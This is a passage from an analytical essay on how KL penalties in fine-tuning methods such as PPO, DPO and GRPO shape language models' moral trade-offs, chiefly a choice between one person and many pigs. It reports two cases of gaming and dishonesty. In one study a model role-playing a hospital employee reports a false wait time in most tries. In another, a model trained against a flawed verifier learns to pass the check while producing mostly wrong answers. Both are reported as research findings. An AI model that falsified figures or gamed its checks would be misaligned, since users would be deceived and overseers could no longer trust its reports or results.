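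The KL penalty is much larger for reversing the majority's view than for exaggerating it. In the dilemma with 100 pigs, a reference model that matches the adults saves the human 77% of the time (counting undecided adults as saving the pigs). A policy that always saves the pigs has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.23), or 1.47 nats. One that always saves the human has, as before, a divergence of 0.26 nats, less than a fifth as much. At β = 0.1, the penalty for always saving the human is 0.026 in reward, which a slight preference among graders for the more common answer could outweigh.

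So if a penalty works at all, it should work better against a model that abandons the human than against one that turns a 77% majority into a rule without exceptions. The boat results look like the second kind of change, but the same answers could have other causes.

### Why a finished model cannot settle the question

Suppose that a finished model saves the 100 pigs 1% of the time, and that its developers used a β of 0.1. By the log-odds rule, any of these histories could have produced it:

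| Reference model saves the pigs | Reward for saving the pigs minus reward for saving the human | Finished model saves the pigs | KL(π‖π0), in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | −0.34 | 1% | 0.22 |
| 1% | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| 0.01% | +0.46 | 1% | 0.04 |

In the first history, the model started out like the adults, and the penalty was too weak to keep it there. In the second, the reference model was already unconventional, and the penalty made no difference. In the third, the reward favored the pigs, and without a penalty the best policy would have saved them every time. The penalty can therefore be blamed in one case and credited in another, although the finished model is the same in all three. More samples from the model can't show which history is true, because that depends on π0, the reward and β, which the studies of finished models described here don't report. A fourth possibility is that the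 developers used no penalty.

The researchers' explanations are therefore guesses. Jotautaitė and colleagues suspect the cause is human text that treats the use of animals as normal, together with training methods that focus on human preferences. Mazeika and colleagues suspect overlapping pretraining data, because larger models have more similar utilities. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) found that models rely on different moral foundations from a representative human sample, and that the difference grows with capability. But more capable models usually differ from weaker ones in data, fine-tuning and reward as well as size.

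Even training unrelated to animals could change a model's trade-offs involving them. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) describes an experiment that altered models' internal activity so that they claimed to be conscious. Their answers to a general social survey became more like people's, and their beliefs about animals' capacities changed.

Comparing successive versions of a product is not much better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 30% of the speciesist statements morally wrong, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 19%. A change in β could have caused the drop, but so could new pretraining data or different example answers. Sometimes testers can't even be sure which version answered. Brazilek and colleagues note that a request for Claude Sonnet 5 returns only that name, with no build number. Researchers have to question the same model before and after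 each stage of training to tell these causes apart, and ideally repeat the last stage with a different β.

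## Tracing the trade-offs through the stages of training

Several studies have compared a model's answers before and after a stage of training, and their results differ on which stage changes the answers most. In one group of models, SFT set the political opinions and later training barely changed them. In a model trained to show concern for animals, reinforcement learning with β at 0.1 weakened that concern more than SFT did.

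### Saving the larger group

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and only one of two groups can survive. Each group has one to five people, who may differ in age, gender, fitness or social status. When the groups differ in size, a utility score ranges from 0 (the model always saves the smaller group) to 1 (it always saves the larger).

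DPO raised this score in all four models with public checkpoints from before and after it. It rose from 0.80 to 0.88 in Tülu 3 70B, from 0.59 to 0.65 in OLMo 2 13B, and from 0.50 (chance) to 0.62 in Instella 3B. Samway and colleagues suspect that the preference data favor saving more people. A weak preference would be enough. If we read the score as a probability, Tülu 3 moved by about 0.6 in log-odds, which at β = 0.1 requires a reward difference of only 0.06.

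The models' stated reasons often moved the other way. In three of the four models, DPO increased the share of reasons that appeal to rules and duties relative to those that appeal to outcomes. This is less odd than it sounds, because the classification counts "all lives are equal" as a rule, and models that often cite it tend to save the larger group. Still, someone who read only the explanations might conclude that these models now gave less weight to the number of lives saved.

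None of this shows a departure from conventional judgment, since most people would presumably save five strangers over one. The choices also never involve an animal. A model can give weight to the number of people saved and still choose one person over any number of pigs, as most models did in the boat dilemmas.

Samway and colleagues also compared six reasoning models, which write out a long deliberation first, with the most similar ordinary models. They asked the ordinary models to reason step by step before answering.

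| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Utility | Main difference between the two |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B → R1 Distill Llama 8B | 0.58 → 0.87 | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning |
| Llama 3.1 70B → R1 Distill Llama 70B | 0.74 → 0.99 | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning |
| Qwen 2.5 32B → QwQ 32B | 0.77 → 0.93 | Further training, including reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 0.94 → 0.96 | Further training, including reinforcement learning |
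| Qwen 3 32B, reasoning off → on | 0.95 → 1.00 | None in training |
| Qwen 3 30B A3B, reasoning off → on | 0.92 → 0.94 | None in training |

The score rose in every pair, and Samway and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may improve a model's handling of numerical trade-offs. But the pairs are a poor test of that. The two largest rises came from imitation, a kind of SFT with no KL penalty. Each Qwen 3 pair compares a single model with its reasoning mode off and on. That leaves QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, with rises of 0.16 and 0.02, and those models probably also differ from their counterparts in other training data.

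The order of reasoning and decision in the prompt affects utility about as much as a stage of training does. Averaged over all the models, utility was 0.79 with prompts that put the reasoning first and 0.64 with prompts that put the decision first. Comparisons between checkpoints therefore need to keep that order fixed.

### Two recipes for the same pretrained model

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 from its base model through SFT and DPO to its final round of reinforcement learning, using scenarios that tempt someone to break a rule. In one, Dana will keep her job and her hospital will earn a bonus if it reports an average emergency-room wait below 30 minutes, but the true average is 38. The model answers both as an observer, who says which option is right, and as Dana. The final model judged the honest figure to be right, but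 as Dana it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 tries.

Each scenario is paired with a version that lacks the temptation. The test measures how much the temptation widens the gap between what the model does and what it judges right, based on the probability it gives to the violation. Across 586 scenarios, the temptation widened this gap by 1.5 percentage points after SFT. DPO left this almost unchanged. Reinforcement learning added another 0.4 points, which may only mean that the model had become more confident in all its answers. These effects are small, but the test can detect large ones, since a direct order to commit the violation moved the final model by about 50 points.

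The choice of fine-tuning recipe mattered more than the later stages. Meta and the research institute Ai2 each fine-tuned the same pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. In Meta's model, the temptation added 2.8 points. In Ai2's version, Tülu 3, it added nothing detectable, either right after SFT or in the final model. A KL penalty in Tülu 3's later stages can't explain that, because there was already no detectable gap when those stages began. Without intermediate checkpoints for Meta's model, we can't tell whether its gap was present at that point.

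Reblitz-Richardson also found that prompt format can distort comparisons between a base model and its descendants. A base model can only continue plain text, so using the same format for every checkpoint means questioning them all in plain text. For OLMo-3's SFT checkpoint, the change of format alone reversed the result. With no temptation in the scenario, the checkpoint leaned 3.3 points towards the violation when acting in its own chat format, and 1.9 points away from it in plain text. The same happened with Tülu 3 but not with Meta's model, so no standard correction will fix the problem. The base model's figure of 1.7 points therefore describes how that model completes text and is not a reliable "before" measurement.

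The growing confidence also affects welfare trade-offs. Rewarding one answer adds to its log-odds, whereas general sharpening multiplies all log-odds by a factor. Suppose a model starts like the adults in the boat study and abandons the human 23% of the time when there are 100 pigs. Doubling its log-odds reduces that to 8%, even without any reward for saving the human. Sharpening could therefore explain the earlier finding that finished models almost never let the human drown. Measuring several dilemmas helps distinguish the two effects, because sharpening pushes each answer further in the direction it already leaned, while a reward for saving animals shifts them all toward saving animals.

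Reasoning changed these models' choices more than the later stages of training did. When Meta's model thought about the stakes before acting, the probability of the violation was 35 points lower than when it merely restated the situation. But reasoning seems to make models favor written rules, even harmful ones. In 264 further scenarios, following an approval procedure would harm someone who wasn't present. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B broke the procedure to protect that person in 54% of cases when it answered immediately, and in 25% when it reasoned first. Reasoning may just make models attend to whatever a prompt makes prominent, which in the car dilemmas is the number of people, so those dilemmas don't show that reasoning generally makes models care more about outcomes.

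### Political opinions under different values of β

The closest thing to an experiment on β is *Value Drifts*, a study of models' political stances. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and, at regular intervals during training, asked them 550 questions about immigration, abortion, climate change and other contested topics. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

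SFT changed the answers quickly, and the direction depended on the data, even though neither dataset is meant to teach political opinions. On immigration, SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. SFT on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points.

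Further training on two popular sets of human and AI preferences then did little to change the models' opinions. One of the three methods that Bhatia and colleagues used, SimPO, has no reference model and therefore no KL penalty. It raised supportive answers on climate change by 27 points, compared with 20 for PPO, and on abortion by 11 points, compared with 5. The penalty may account for some of that difference, but the researchers mainly attribute the limited change overall to the data. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differ mostly in style and length, and seldom in the opinion they express, so they provide little training signal for changing a model's opinions.

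They therefore built a dataset of 9,453 prompts in which one answer supports a position and the other opposes it. With this dataset, the results depended heavily on the training method. When the supportive answer was preferred, support for immigration rose by 53 points under DPO, by 15 under SimPO, and not at all under PPO. When they reversed the preferences, PPO still changed support by only 2 points.

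Opinions could stay flat under PPO because the penalty is strong or because the run failed to learn anything. The researchers therefore varied β. The opinions hardly moved with a large β and moved more with a smaller one. This is the best direct evidence here that a KL penalty can keep a model's contested judgments stable even when the reward favors changing them.

The DPO results are harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues write that the model stayed closer to the reference with a smaller β and drifted further with a larger one. The derivation of DPO by Rafailov and colleagues, in which β is the same penalty weight, implies the reverse, at least if training runs until the policy stops changing. A study of β should therefore also report the KL divergence that each run reached.

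### A starting model with more concern for animals

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), who also worked on HarvestBench, changed the starting model through midtraining. This is further training on documents, after pretraining and before the model learns to act as an assistant. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite write about 3,000 policy memos, research abstracts and news articles. The documents present concern for welfare as something that competent institutions have and that leads to better results, without ever telling the reader to care about animals.

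To measure the effect, Brazilek and Tidmarsh created ANIMA, a set of 26 questions, such as how a city might relocate a colony of foxes from a park. Another model checks each answer against criteria like whether it considers the animals' interests and offers less harmful alternatives. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained one copy of an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the documents and another on question-and-answer pairs about animals, then put both through ordinary SFT unrelated to animals.

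| Ordinary SFT examples afterwards | ANIMA score after documents | ANIMA score after question-and-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples, a tiny amount by commercial standards. The comparison was already uneven, because the documents contained 27 times as many relevant tokens. In a forum post about the work, the researchers accept that making such values last will probably require some explicit way of preserving them.

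The right-hand column shows that training on examples unrelated to animals raised the ANIMA score by 11 points. Such examples also raised the score of a plain pretrained Llama, from 10% to about 20% with one dataset and 17% with another. ANIMA therefore partly measures the ability to answer a question properly. It doesn't measure trade-offs, because no question asks how many animals would justify a person's death. The document-trained models also showed more compassion towards people in a separate test, so a high ANIMA score doesn't mean that a model would abandon the stranger for the pigs.

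In another experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh followed training on the documents with either SFT or reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used GRPO and a reward model that scores general helpfulness. SFT greatly reduced the ANIMA score, but GRPO did not. We would expect this if a KL penalty protected what the starting model had learned, but they don't state the β. We would also expect it if concern for animals didn't affect the reward model's scores, or if GRPO had barely changed the model.

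### Helpfulness data and coding data

A follow-up study found the opposite. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, took a Llama 3.1 8B trained on the same kind of animal documents and gave it either SFT on 5,000 examples or GRPO on 1,500 prompts. In each case they compared general helpfulness data with coding data. Both GRPO runs had β at 0.1. These are the scores on 30 English questions from a later version of ANIMA:

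| Training after the documents | ANIMA score |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| SFT on coding | 65.2% |
| SFT on helpfulness | 35.7% |
| GRPO on coding, β = 0.1 | 30.3% |
| GRPO on helpfulness, β = 0.1 | 15.4% |

(One summary table in the paper labels the GRPO scores as covering all languages, but the text and the appendix both say that they cover these 30 questions.)

Helpfulness data did more damage than coding data under both methods. Seawell and colleagues think helpfulness training competes with moral values for the same internal representations, while coding uses different ones. They add that reward models trained on human preferences are unlikely to reward unrequested remarks about animals, and may penalize them.

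Both GRPO runs ended with scores far below the starting model's, so a KL penalty with a β of 0.1 did not preserve the answers. This isn't surprising given the log-odds rule. If we treat the score as the probability of passing a criterion, the fall from 60.2% to 15.4% is a shift of about 2.1 in log-odds, and a reward difference of 0.21 would be enough to cause it.

I doubt that the fall measures a change in values alone. On a general test of moral reasoning in three languages, the two GRPO models scored 28% and 26%, about half what the two SFT models scored, so the GRPO models may have been giving worse answers to everything. The model with helpfulness SFT shows signs of the same problem. It passed only 22% of ANIMA's control questions, which check that a model doesn't extend moral concern to things that can't feel, compared with 56% before. Two of 20 sampled answers were partly gibberish.

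The comparison between the two GRPO runs is also weaker than the one between the SFT runs, because the helpfulness and coding runs used different reward models. Seawell and colleagues acknowledge this. The 15-point difference could come from the prompts, the reward models or both.

The helpfulness run is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment in which GRPO did no harm, because both used an OpenAssistant reward model built on the DeBERTa network. The results may differ because some of the earlier runs had a prompt telling the model to plan its answer as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and some of the documents had said that such assistants naturally care about animals. Training could then have strengthened that association. A difference in β could also explain the results, and nobody can rule that out without the missing value.

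### The missing test

These are the KL settings behind the results:

| Study | Training it compares | KL setting |
|---|---|---|
| Samway and colleagues | SFT and DPO in four released models | Chosen by each developer, not varied |
| Reblitz-Richardson | SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in OLMo-3 and Tülu 3 | Chosen by the developer, not varied |
| Bhatia and colleagues | SFT, then PPO, DPO or SimPO | Several values of β for PPO and DPO |
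| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | Documents, then SFT or GRPO | No penalty in SFT, no stated β for GRPO |
| Seawell and colleagues | Documents, then SFT or GRPO | No penalty in SFT, β = 0.1 for GRPO |

Only one study here varies β, and it is about politics. Neither of the two studies on animals makes a model choose between animals and a person. An experiment that varied β and included that choice could go as follows.

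1. **Prepare two reference models.** Take an instruction-tuned model, and make a copy with further training on documents about animal welfare. Each serves as π0 for its own runs.
2. **Question both before training.** Put one human in one boat and N animals in the other, with N going up in tenfold steps from one to a billion. Use several species, and take the usual precautions over format, order and undecided answers. Ask for a bare verdict, so that token probabilities give the log-odds, and repeat some of the questions with reasoning.
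3. **Ask people the same questions.** This needs a new survey for anything above 100 animals.
4. **Fix two rewards.** One is an ordinary reward model for helpfulness, which stays frozen throughout. The other is the same except on rescue dilemmas, where it adds up welfare: saving the animals earns 0.01 × N − 1 more than saving the human, with this difference limited to between −1 and 1. (Without the limit, a billion pigs would earn about ten million, and no practical β could compete.) Keep some species, and all numbers above 10,000, out of the training prompts.
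5. **Train with several values of β.** Values of 0, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3, with five random seeds each, make 120 runs across the two models and two rewards. Change nothing else. The original GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation within its group, which can turn a slight preference into a strong one, so switch that off. Continue until the reward and the KL divergence level off, and record both.
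6. **Add a control.** Run a few seeds with a random reward. Any movement in those runs comes from the training process itself.
7. **Compare log-odds.** For every N, subtract π0's log-odds of saving the animals from the trained model's, then do the same with the survey's. The first difference shows how far training moved the model, and the second how far the model ended up from people.

The cost should be manageable. Seawell and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model on consumer graphics cards, by adjusting a small set of added parameters.

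With the welfare-adding reward, the log-odds rule predicts that the log-odds will rise by 1/β for 200 or more pigs, where the reward difference reaches its limit of 1. As another check, the same reward should add the same amount to the log-odds of both reference models, so the gap between them should be the same after training as before, at every β above zero.

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
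| The shift from π0 grows in proportion to 1/β | The penalty works as the formula says, and developers can choose β for the shift they will tolerate |
| The shift grows as β falls, then stops growing | Something else limits the change at low β, perhaps that the model rarely produces the answer and so rarely earns the reward for it |
| The shift is small at every β, including zero | The penalty is not what holds the model in place. If the reward did not rise either, the training failed and the run tells us nothing |
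| The model stays near π0 but far from people | The penalty works, but the reference model is the problem |
| The model moves closer to people as β falls | The reward is more conventional than π0, and the penalty is holding back a correction |
| Seeds with the same β differ more than runs with different β | β is too unreliable a control, and developers should aim for a measured shift instead |
| The answers match people's up to 10,000 animals and depart from them at a million | Tests with small numbers give false reassurance |

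The penalty keeps trade-offs conventional only if a model trained with the welfare-adding reward stays close to people's answers at every N under the β values developers use in practice, and moves away from those answers when β is zero. The researchers should decide what counts as "close" before they see the results.

The helpfulness reward is closer to ordinary training, since many developers train models for general helpfulness but few would deliberately reward one for adding up welfare. If the boat answers change under the helpfulness reward but not under the random one, then ordinary training is already changing the trade-offs, and comparing the results at different values of β would show how much of that change a penalty can prevent.

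## Weakening the penalty or training for longer

The earlier calculations used one reference model, one reward and one value of β, but a released model has usually gone through several stages of training with different settings. By the log-odds rule, each stage adds Δr/β to the log-odds of saving the pigs. Lowering β makes that shift larger, and setting β to zero removes any limit on it. Developers can also repeat the shift by using each stage's finished model as the reference for the next.

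The effect of longer training depends on the penalty. With π0 and β fixed, there is one best policy, and longer training brings the model closer to it until the model stops changing. Without a penalty, training keeps shifting probability toward the answer with the higher reward, as long as the rewards differ.

### Four gentle stages

Suppose again that the reference model saves the pigs 2% of the time, that saving them earns 1 more unit of reward than saving the stranger, and that β is 1. One stage of training raises the 2% to 5%, which most people would find acceptable. The developers then freeze this model, make it the new reference, and train again with the same reward and the same β.

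| After stage | Policy saves the pigs | KL from the previous stage's model, in nats | KL from the original π0, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 13% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 29% | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 53% | 0.12 | 1.38 |

Each stage multiplies the odds by e, so four stages multiply them by e⁴, as does one stage at β = 0.25. In general, k stages at a given β are equivalent to one stage at β/k. Ten stages at β = 1 would take the model to 99.8%.

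The third column is worrying because the final model is 1.38 nats from where it began, although no stage moves the model more than 0.12 nats from its own reference and the four figures sum to only 0.27. The KL divergence between the first and last models can exceed the sum of the divergences at each stage. A developer who logs only the divergence from the current reference would therefore see four small changes. Also measuring against a saved copy of the first π0 would reveal the drift with little extra effort.

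Resets also give the early stages a lasting influence. If π0 never changes, the best policy in the last stage depends only on that stage's reward and β, so a long enough last stage erases whatever the earlier ones did. With resets the shifts accumulate. A stage whose graders favored the pigs leaves its mark on the final model even if every later stage is indifferent. (Stages that pull in opposite directions can cancel out.)

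There are compromises between a fixed reference and a full reset. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, penalize distance from both π0 and the current policy πt, with weights α and 1 − α. They show that the best policy for each round is

π(y) = π0(y)^α × πt(y)^(1−α) × exp( A(y)/β ) / Z,

where A(y) is the reward of a response minus the average reward that πt earns. Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary penalty, and setting it to 0 gives a reset in every round. For our two answers, each round keeps a fraction 1 − α of the shift so far and adds Δr/β. The total shift therefore levels off at Δr/(αβ), as if the penalty weight were αβ. With β at 1, the pigs' share levels off at 53% if α is 0.25 and at 99.8% if α is 0.1. Any tie to the original model sets some ceiling, but a weak tie sets one too high to matter.

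Developers have a practical reason to let a model move further from π0. In a helpfulness test judged by another language model, answers from training with the mixed penalty beat π0's 88% of the time, against 81% for standard PPO. He and colleagues argue that a penalty towards π0 alone rules out good policies whose answers π0 would seldom have given. That may well be true of helpfulness, but a helpfulness test would not show how the change affects the fire example.

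### Curves that rise and then fall

Further optimization is harmful only if the reward is wrong somewhere. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the harm grows. They needed a true score to compare with the one that training maximizes, and human labels were too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. They then optimized a GPT-3 policy against a proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n, and tracked the gold score. Overoptimization occurred when the gold score, after rising at first, fell while the proxy score kept climbing.

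Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's gold score to zero. Two curves fit the results:

- best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that d, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e times that d, or about 7.4 times the divergence. Under reinforcement learning, the divergence must therefore grow well beyond its value at the peak before the model is worse than when training started. The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

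Larger reward models and more labels raised the gold score. A larger policy gained less from training, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling the steps about quadrupled the divergence.

When Gao and colleagues varied β, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the run early would have done. At a given divergence, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. They therefore set β to zero in all their other experiments, but warned that the result might be sensitive to their training settings. Their finding concerns average scores, so two policies with the same gold score and divergence could still treat the fire differently.

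Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall in the gold score to responses unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. If the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise of the same variance, and both follow a bell curve, half of every gain in the proxy score is real, so the true quality keeps rising, but more slowly.

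These curves carry over poorly to moral questions. The gold model is correct by definition, and the researchers acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between what labelers mark as better and what people want. If labelers sincerely preferred answers that add up welfare, and the proxy learned this preference perfectly, both scores would rise together without a peak as the model abandoned the stranger. Developers can use a falling gold score to detect that the reward model has learned its graders' preferences incorrectly, but not that the graders disagree with the public.

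Later work has extended the curves without overturning them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model, when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. Correcting for length did not stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse. Models that were small or had a small KL budget relied most on simple features such as length, so a tight budget can favor crude shortcuts, at least in style. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) criticizes earlier research for taking the proxy as given. Its theory treats the permitted divergence and the amount of preference data as separate budgets, which makes sense because a divergence that is safe with a million comparisons may not be safe with two thousand.

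### Which recipes still have a penalty

Much of today's reinforcement learning replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests. Lambert considers such rewards much less prone to overoptimization than reward models, and gives this as a reason the KL penalty now plays a smaller role. Many published recipes for reasoning models leave the penalty out.

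Developers' stated reasons for dropping the KL penalty are mostly about speed and computing resources. According to Lambert, the team behind GLM-5 removed it to make reinforcement learning improve the model faster, and the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have no reference model at all. When Lambert and his colleagues tested a small penalty for TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, it made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they settled on β = 0. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, was trained without the penalty because the policy and the reference model did not both fit into the memory of its developers' two graphics processors.

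Some evidence points the other way. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a KL term collapsed when the only reward came at the end of a long task, and its error rate rose during training. The paper therefore uses a KL penalty with a weight of 0.04 for GRPO. However, this penalty measures distance from the policy that generated the latest batch of responses, so in effect the reference resets with every batch.

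| Recipe | Penalty towards a fixed π0 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | None | Faster improvement |
| Kimi K2 to K3 | None | Not given by Lambert |
| TMax | None | A small penalty lowered the reward |
| *Aryabhata 2* | None | Not enough memory |
| GRPO in *Target Policy Optimization*, trained from scratch | None, but 0.04 towards the latest sampling policy | Training collapsed without it |
| open-instruct, public training code | β = 0.05 | Not given by Lambert |

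The last row is a setting in the code that developers can change. Lambert gives an example of a run that used the same code with β set to zero. The policy's divergence from its starting point rose and then fluctuated over about a million sampled responses, a shape he calls healthy.

The table does not include the companies with the strongest models. OpenAI published the penalty weights from its early experiments on summaries, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have disclosed whether they train their current models with a KL penalty, what β is, which checkpoint serves as π0 or how often it changes. They also keep their rewards private. Anyone who claims that the KL penalty keeps the boat test's Claude, GPT and Gemini models conventional is therefore guessing that those models were trained with one.

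### Clipping limits each update

Recipes without a penalty usually keep clipping, which is easy to mistake for a substitute. PPO and GRPO generate a batch of responses with the current policy πt and then adjust the model. For each token they compute a ratio ρ, the token's new probability divided by its probability under πt, and an advantage A, which is positive if the response did better than expected. They then maximize the average of

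min( ρ × A, clip(ρ) × A ),

where clip(ρ) cuts the ratio off at limits such as 0.8 and 1.2. If a response did well, raising ρ above 1.2 earns nothing more, so the update has no reason to go further. *Aryabhata 2* has separate upper and lower limits.

Clipping slows the change but doesn't limit the total change, because its limit resets with each batch and the changes compound. If the verdict in the fire example is a single token and each update raises its probability by the full factor of 1.2, the share of responses that save the pigs goes from 2% to 53% in eighteen updates. The four gentle stages ended at the same share, and most runs make many more than eighteen updates.

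Gao and colleagues note that the pull towards a recent policy still indirectly made the divergence from the starting policy grow much more slowly. It also seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and they did not know why.

The newest methods tie the policy even more closely to recent versions of itself. In long agent tasks, the copy of the model that generates responses can differ slightly from the copy in training, because it is a few updates old or because the programs running the two copies compute probabilities differently. Lambert reports that this mismatch, not drift from the starting model, now limits such training. In TMax, training became less stable once tasks ran past ten turns, and the problem was absent below five. GLM-5, Kimi and a method called DPPO ignore tokens on which the two copies disagree too much. These methods don't keep the model's moral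 judgments near those of π0, because both copies can drift away from π0 together.

### Staying near the start without a penalty

A model may move less than these calculations suggest, even when β is zero. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own samples, so training mostly reinforces things it already does. *RL's Razor*, a 2026 study that Lambert summarizes, found that among the many policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends towards those with a small KL divergence from the starting model. SFT moves further for the same performance. How much a model forgot about its old tasks closely followed the KL divergence measured on the new task (R² = 0.96). When the researchers varied parts of the training method, training on the model's own samples accounted for the whole difference between reinforcement learning and SFT.

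In a separate experiment he describes, researchers trained models to navigate from pictures using directions such as north and east, then tested them with left and right. Accuracy on the changed task rose from 80.8% to 91.8% after reinforcement learning and fell from 80.8% to 1.3% after SFT.

This is reassuring for abilities that the reward doesn't depend on, but much less so for the model's judgment about the pigs if the reward favors saving them. Every high-scoring policy then saves the pigs, and the one closest to π0 does so while changing little else. Staying close to π0 protects a moral judgment only if the model can score highly without changing that judgment.

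The difficulty of reinforcing very rare answers doesn't help much here either, because an answer given 2% of the time will come up many times in a run of any length. And even if reinforcement learning can only amplify what is already there, it can still amplify the 3% or 23% of human-like answers that save the pigs.

### How far, but not which way

Two studies from 2026 examine verifiers that accept some wrong answers. They cover arithmetic and string puzzles, but they clarify what a KL penalty can guarantee.

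Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, consider a reward of 1 for accepted responses and 0 for the rest. Let p0 be the share of the reference model's responses that the verifier accepts, let p be the share during training, and let K be the KL divergence so far. If training starts at π0 and follows the exact gradient, the penalized objective p − β × K never falls below its initial value p0. Hence

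K ≤ (p − p0)/β.

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, implies that the probability of any set of responses can change by at most √(K/2). Applying this to the accepted responses and combining it with the earlier bound on K gives p − p0 ≤ 1/(2β).

In the fire example, with a reward of 1 for saving the pigs and 0 for saving the stranger, the share of answers that save the pigs can rise by at most 50 percentage points at β = 1 and 10 points at β = 5. At β = 0.1 the bound is 500 points, which is uninformative because no share can rise by more than 100. The bound is loose, since the log-odds rule gives a rise of only 3 points at β = 1, but it applies throughout training, including before the policy has converged.

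The same paper proves that the penalty cannot guarantee an improvement. If the labels "right" and "wrong" are swapped among the responses that the verifier accepts, the rewards, samples and updates stay the same. A penalty that made wrong answers rarer under the original labels would therefore make right answers rarer under the swapped ones. Only information from outside the reward can distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

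Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace six digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two of the twelve output digits, and each prompt contained a hint with a correct ending and a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of GRPO with no KL penalty, the share of responses the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. When the researchers checked a random quarter of the accepted responses and trained against the errors they found, 95.2% of responses were correct.

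The experiment did not test a penalty, but we can estimate the best result one could have produced. Correct and incorrect responses earn the same reward if the verifier accepts them, so the ideal penalized policy keeps them in the same proportions as π0. About 44% of the accepted responses were correct at the start. If we treat all the prompts as alike, a penalized model could have ended with up to 44% correct answers, which is poor but far better than 2.2%.

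In the other study, the penalty reduced accuracy. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny network of 101,706 parameters on single-digit multiplication. For each of the 64 problems, the verifier accepted the right answer and one particular wrong one. When every problem had its own wrong answer, training without a penalty almost eliminated the wrong answers and reached an accuracy of 0.978. Raising β to 0.3 cut the accuracy to 0.821. The network still learned, since the starting model's accuracy was only 0.441. But roughly 13% of the starting model's accepted answers were wrong, and the penalty preserved that proportion, so accuracy could not exceed about 0.87.

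The wrong answers disappeared in the unpenalized runs because all the problems share one set of parameters. Training on a problem where a wrong answer is rewarded raises that answer's probability on every problem, and training on a problem where it isn't rewarded lowers it. In runs with GRPO and no penalty, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong fell by 10 percentage points when each wrong answer was rewarded on only one problem, and rose by 66 points when the same wrong answer was rewarded on all of them. The effect disappeared in a test where each problem had its own copy of the network. Whether wrong answers became more or less common also depended on the learning rate. At high rates, even a wrong answer that was rewarded on only one problem became more common.

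Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only when the starting model's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix that training would reach. It probably would have helped in the digit puzzle, and it did not help in the multiplication task. For a moral dilemma, whether it helps depends on whether the graders or π0 have better judgment, and a developer who knew that could write a better reward instead.

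### Rewards that ignore animals

Few developers would reward a model for saving the pigs, and a reward for correct code doesn't depend on them. The fire answer is therefore unchanged in the optimal policy at any β above zero. In practice the answer might still change, because real training doesn't reach the optimal policy and often has no penalty.

The multiplication task suggests how this could happen. If brief, businesslike answers get higher rewards on thousands of coding prompts, the shared parameters may make the model briefer and more businesslike about animals too. This is conjecture. The problems in that task shared a single two-digit string, which is much more specific than a moral outlook, and the network was far smaller than any language model.

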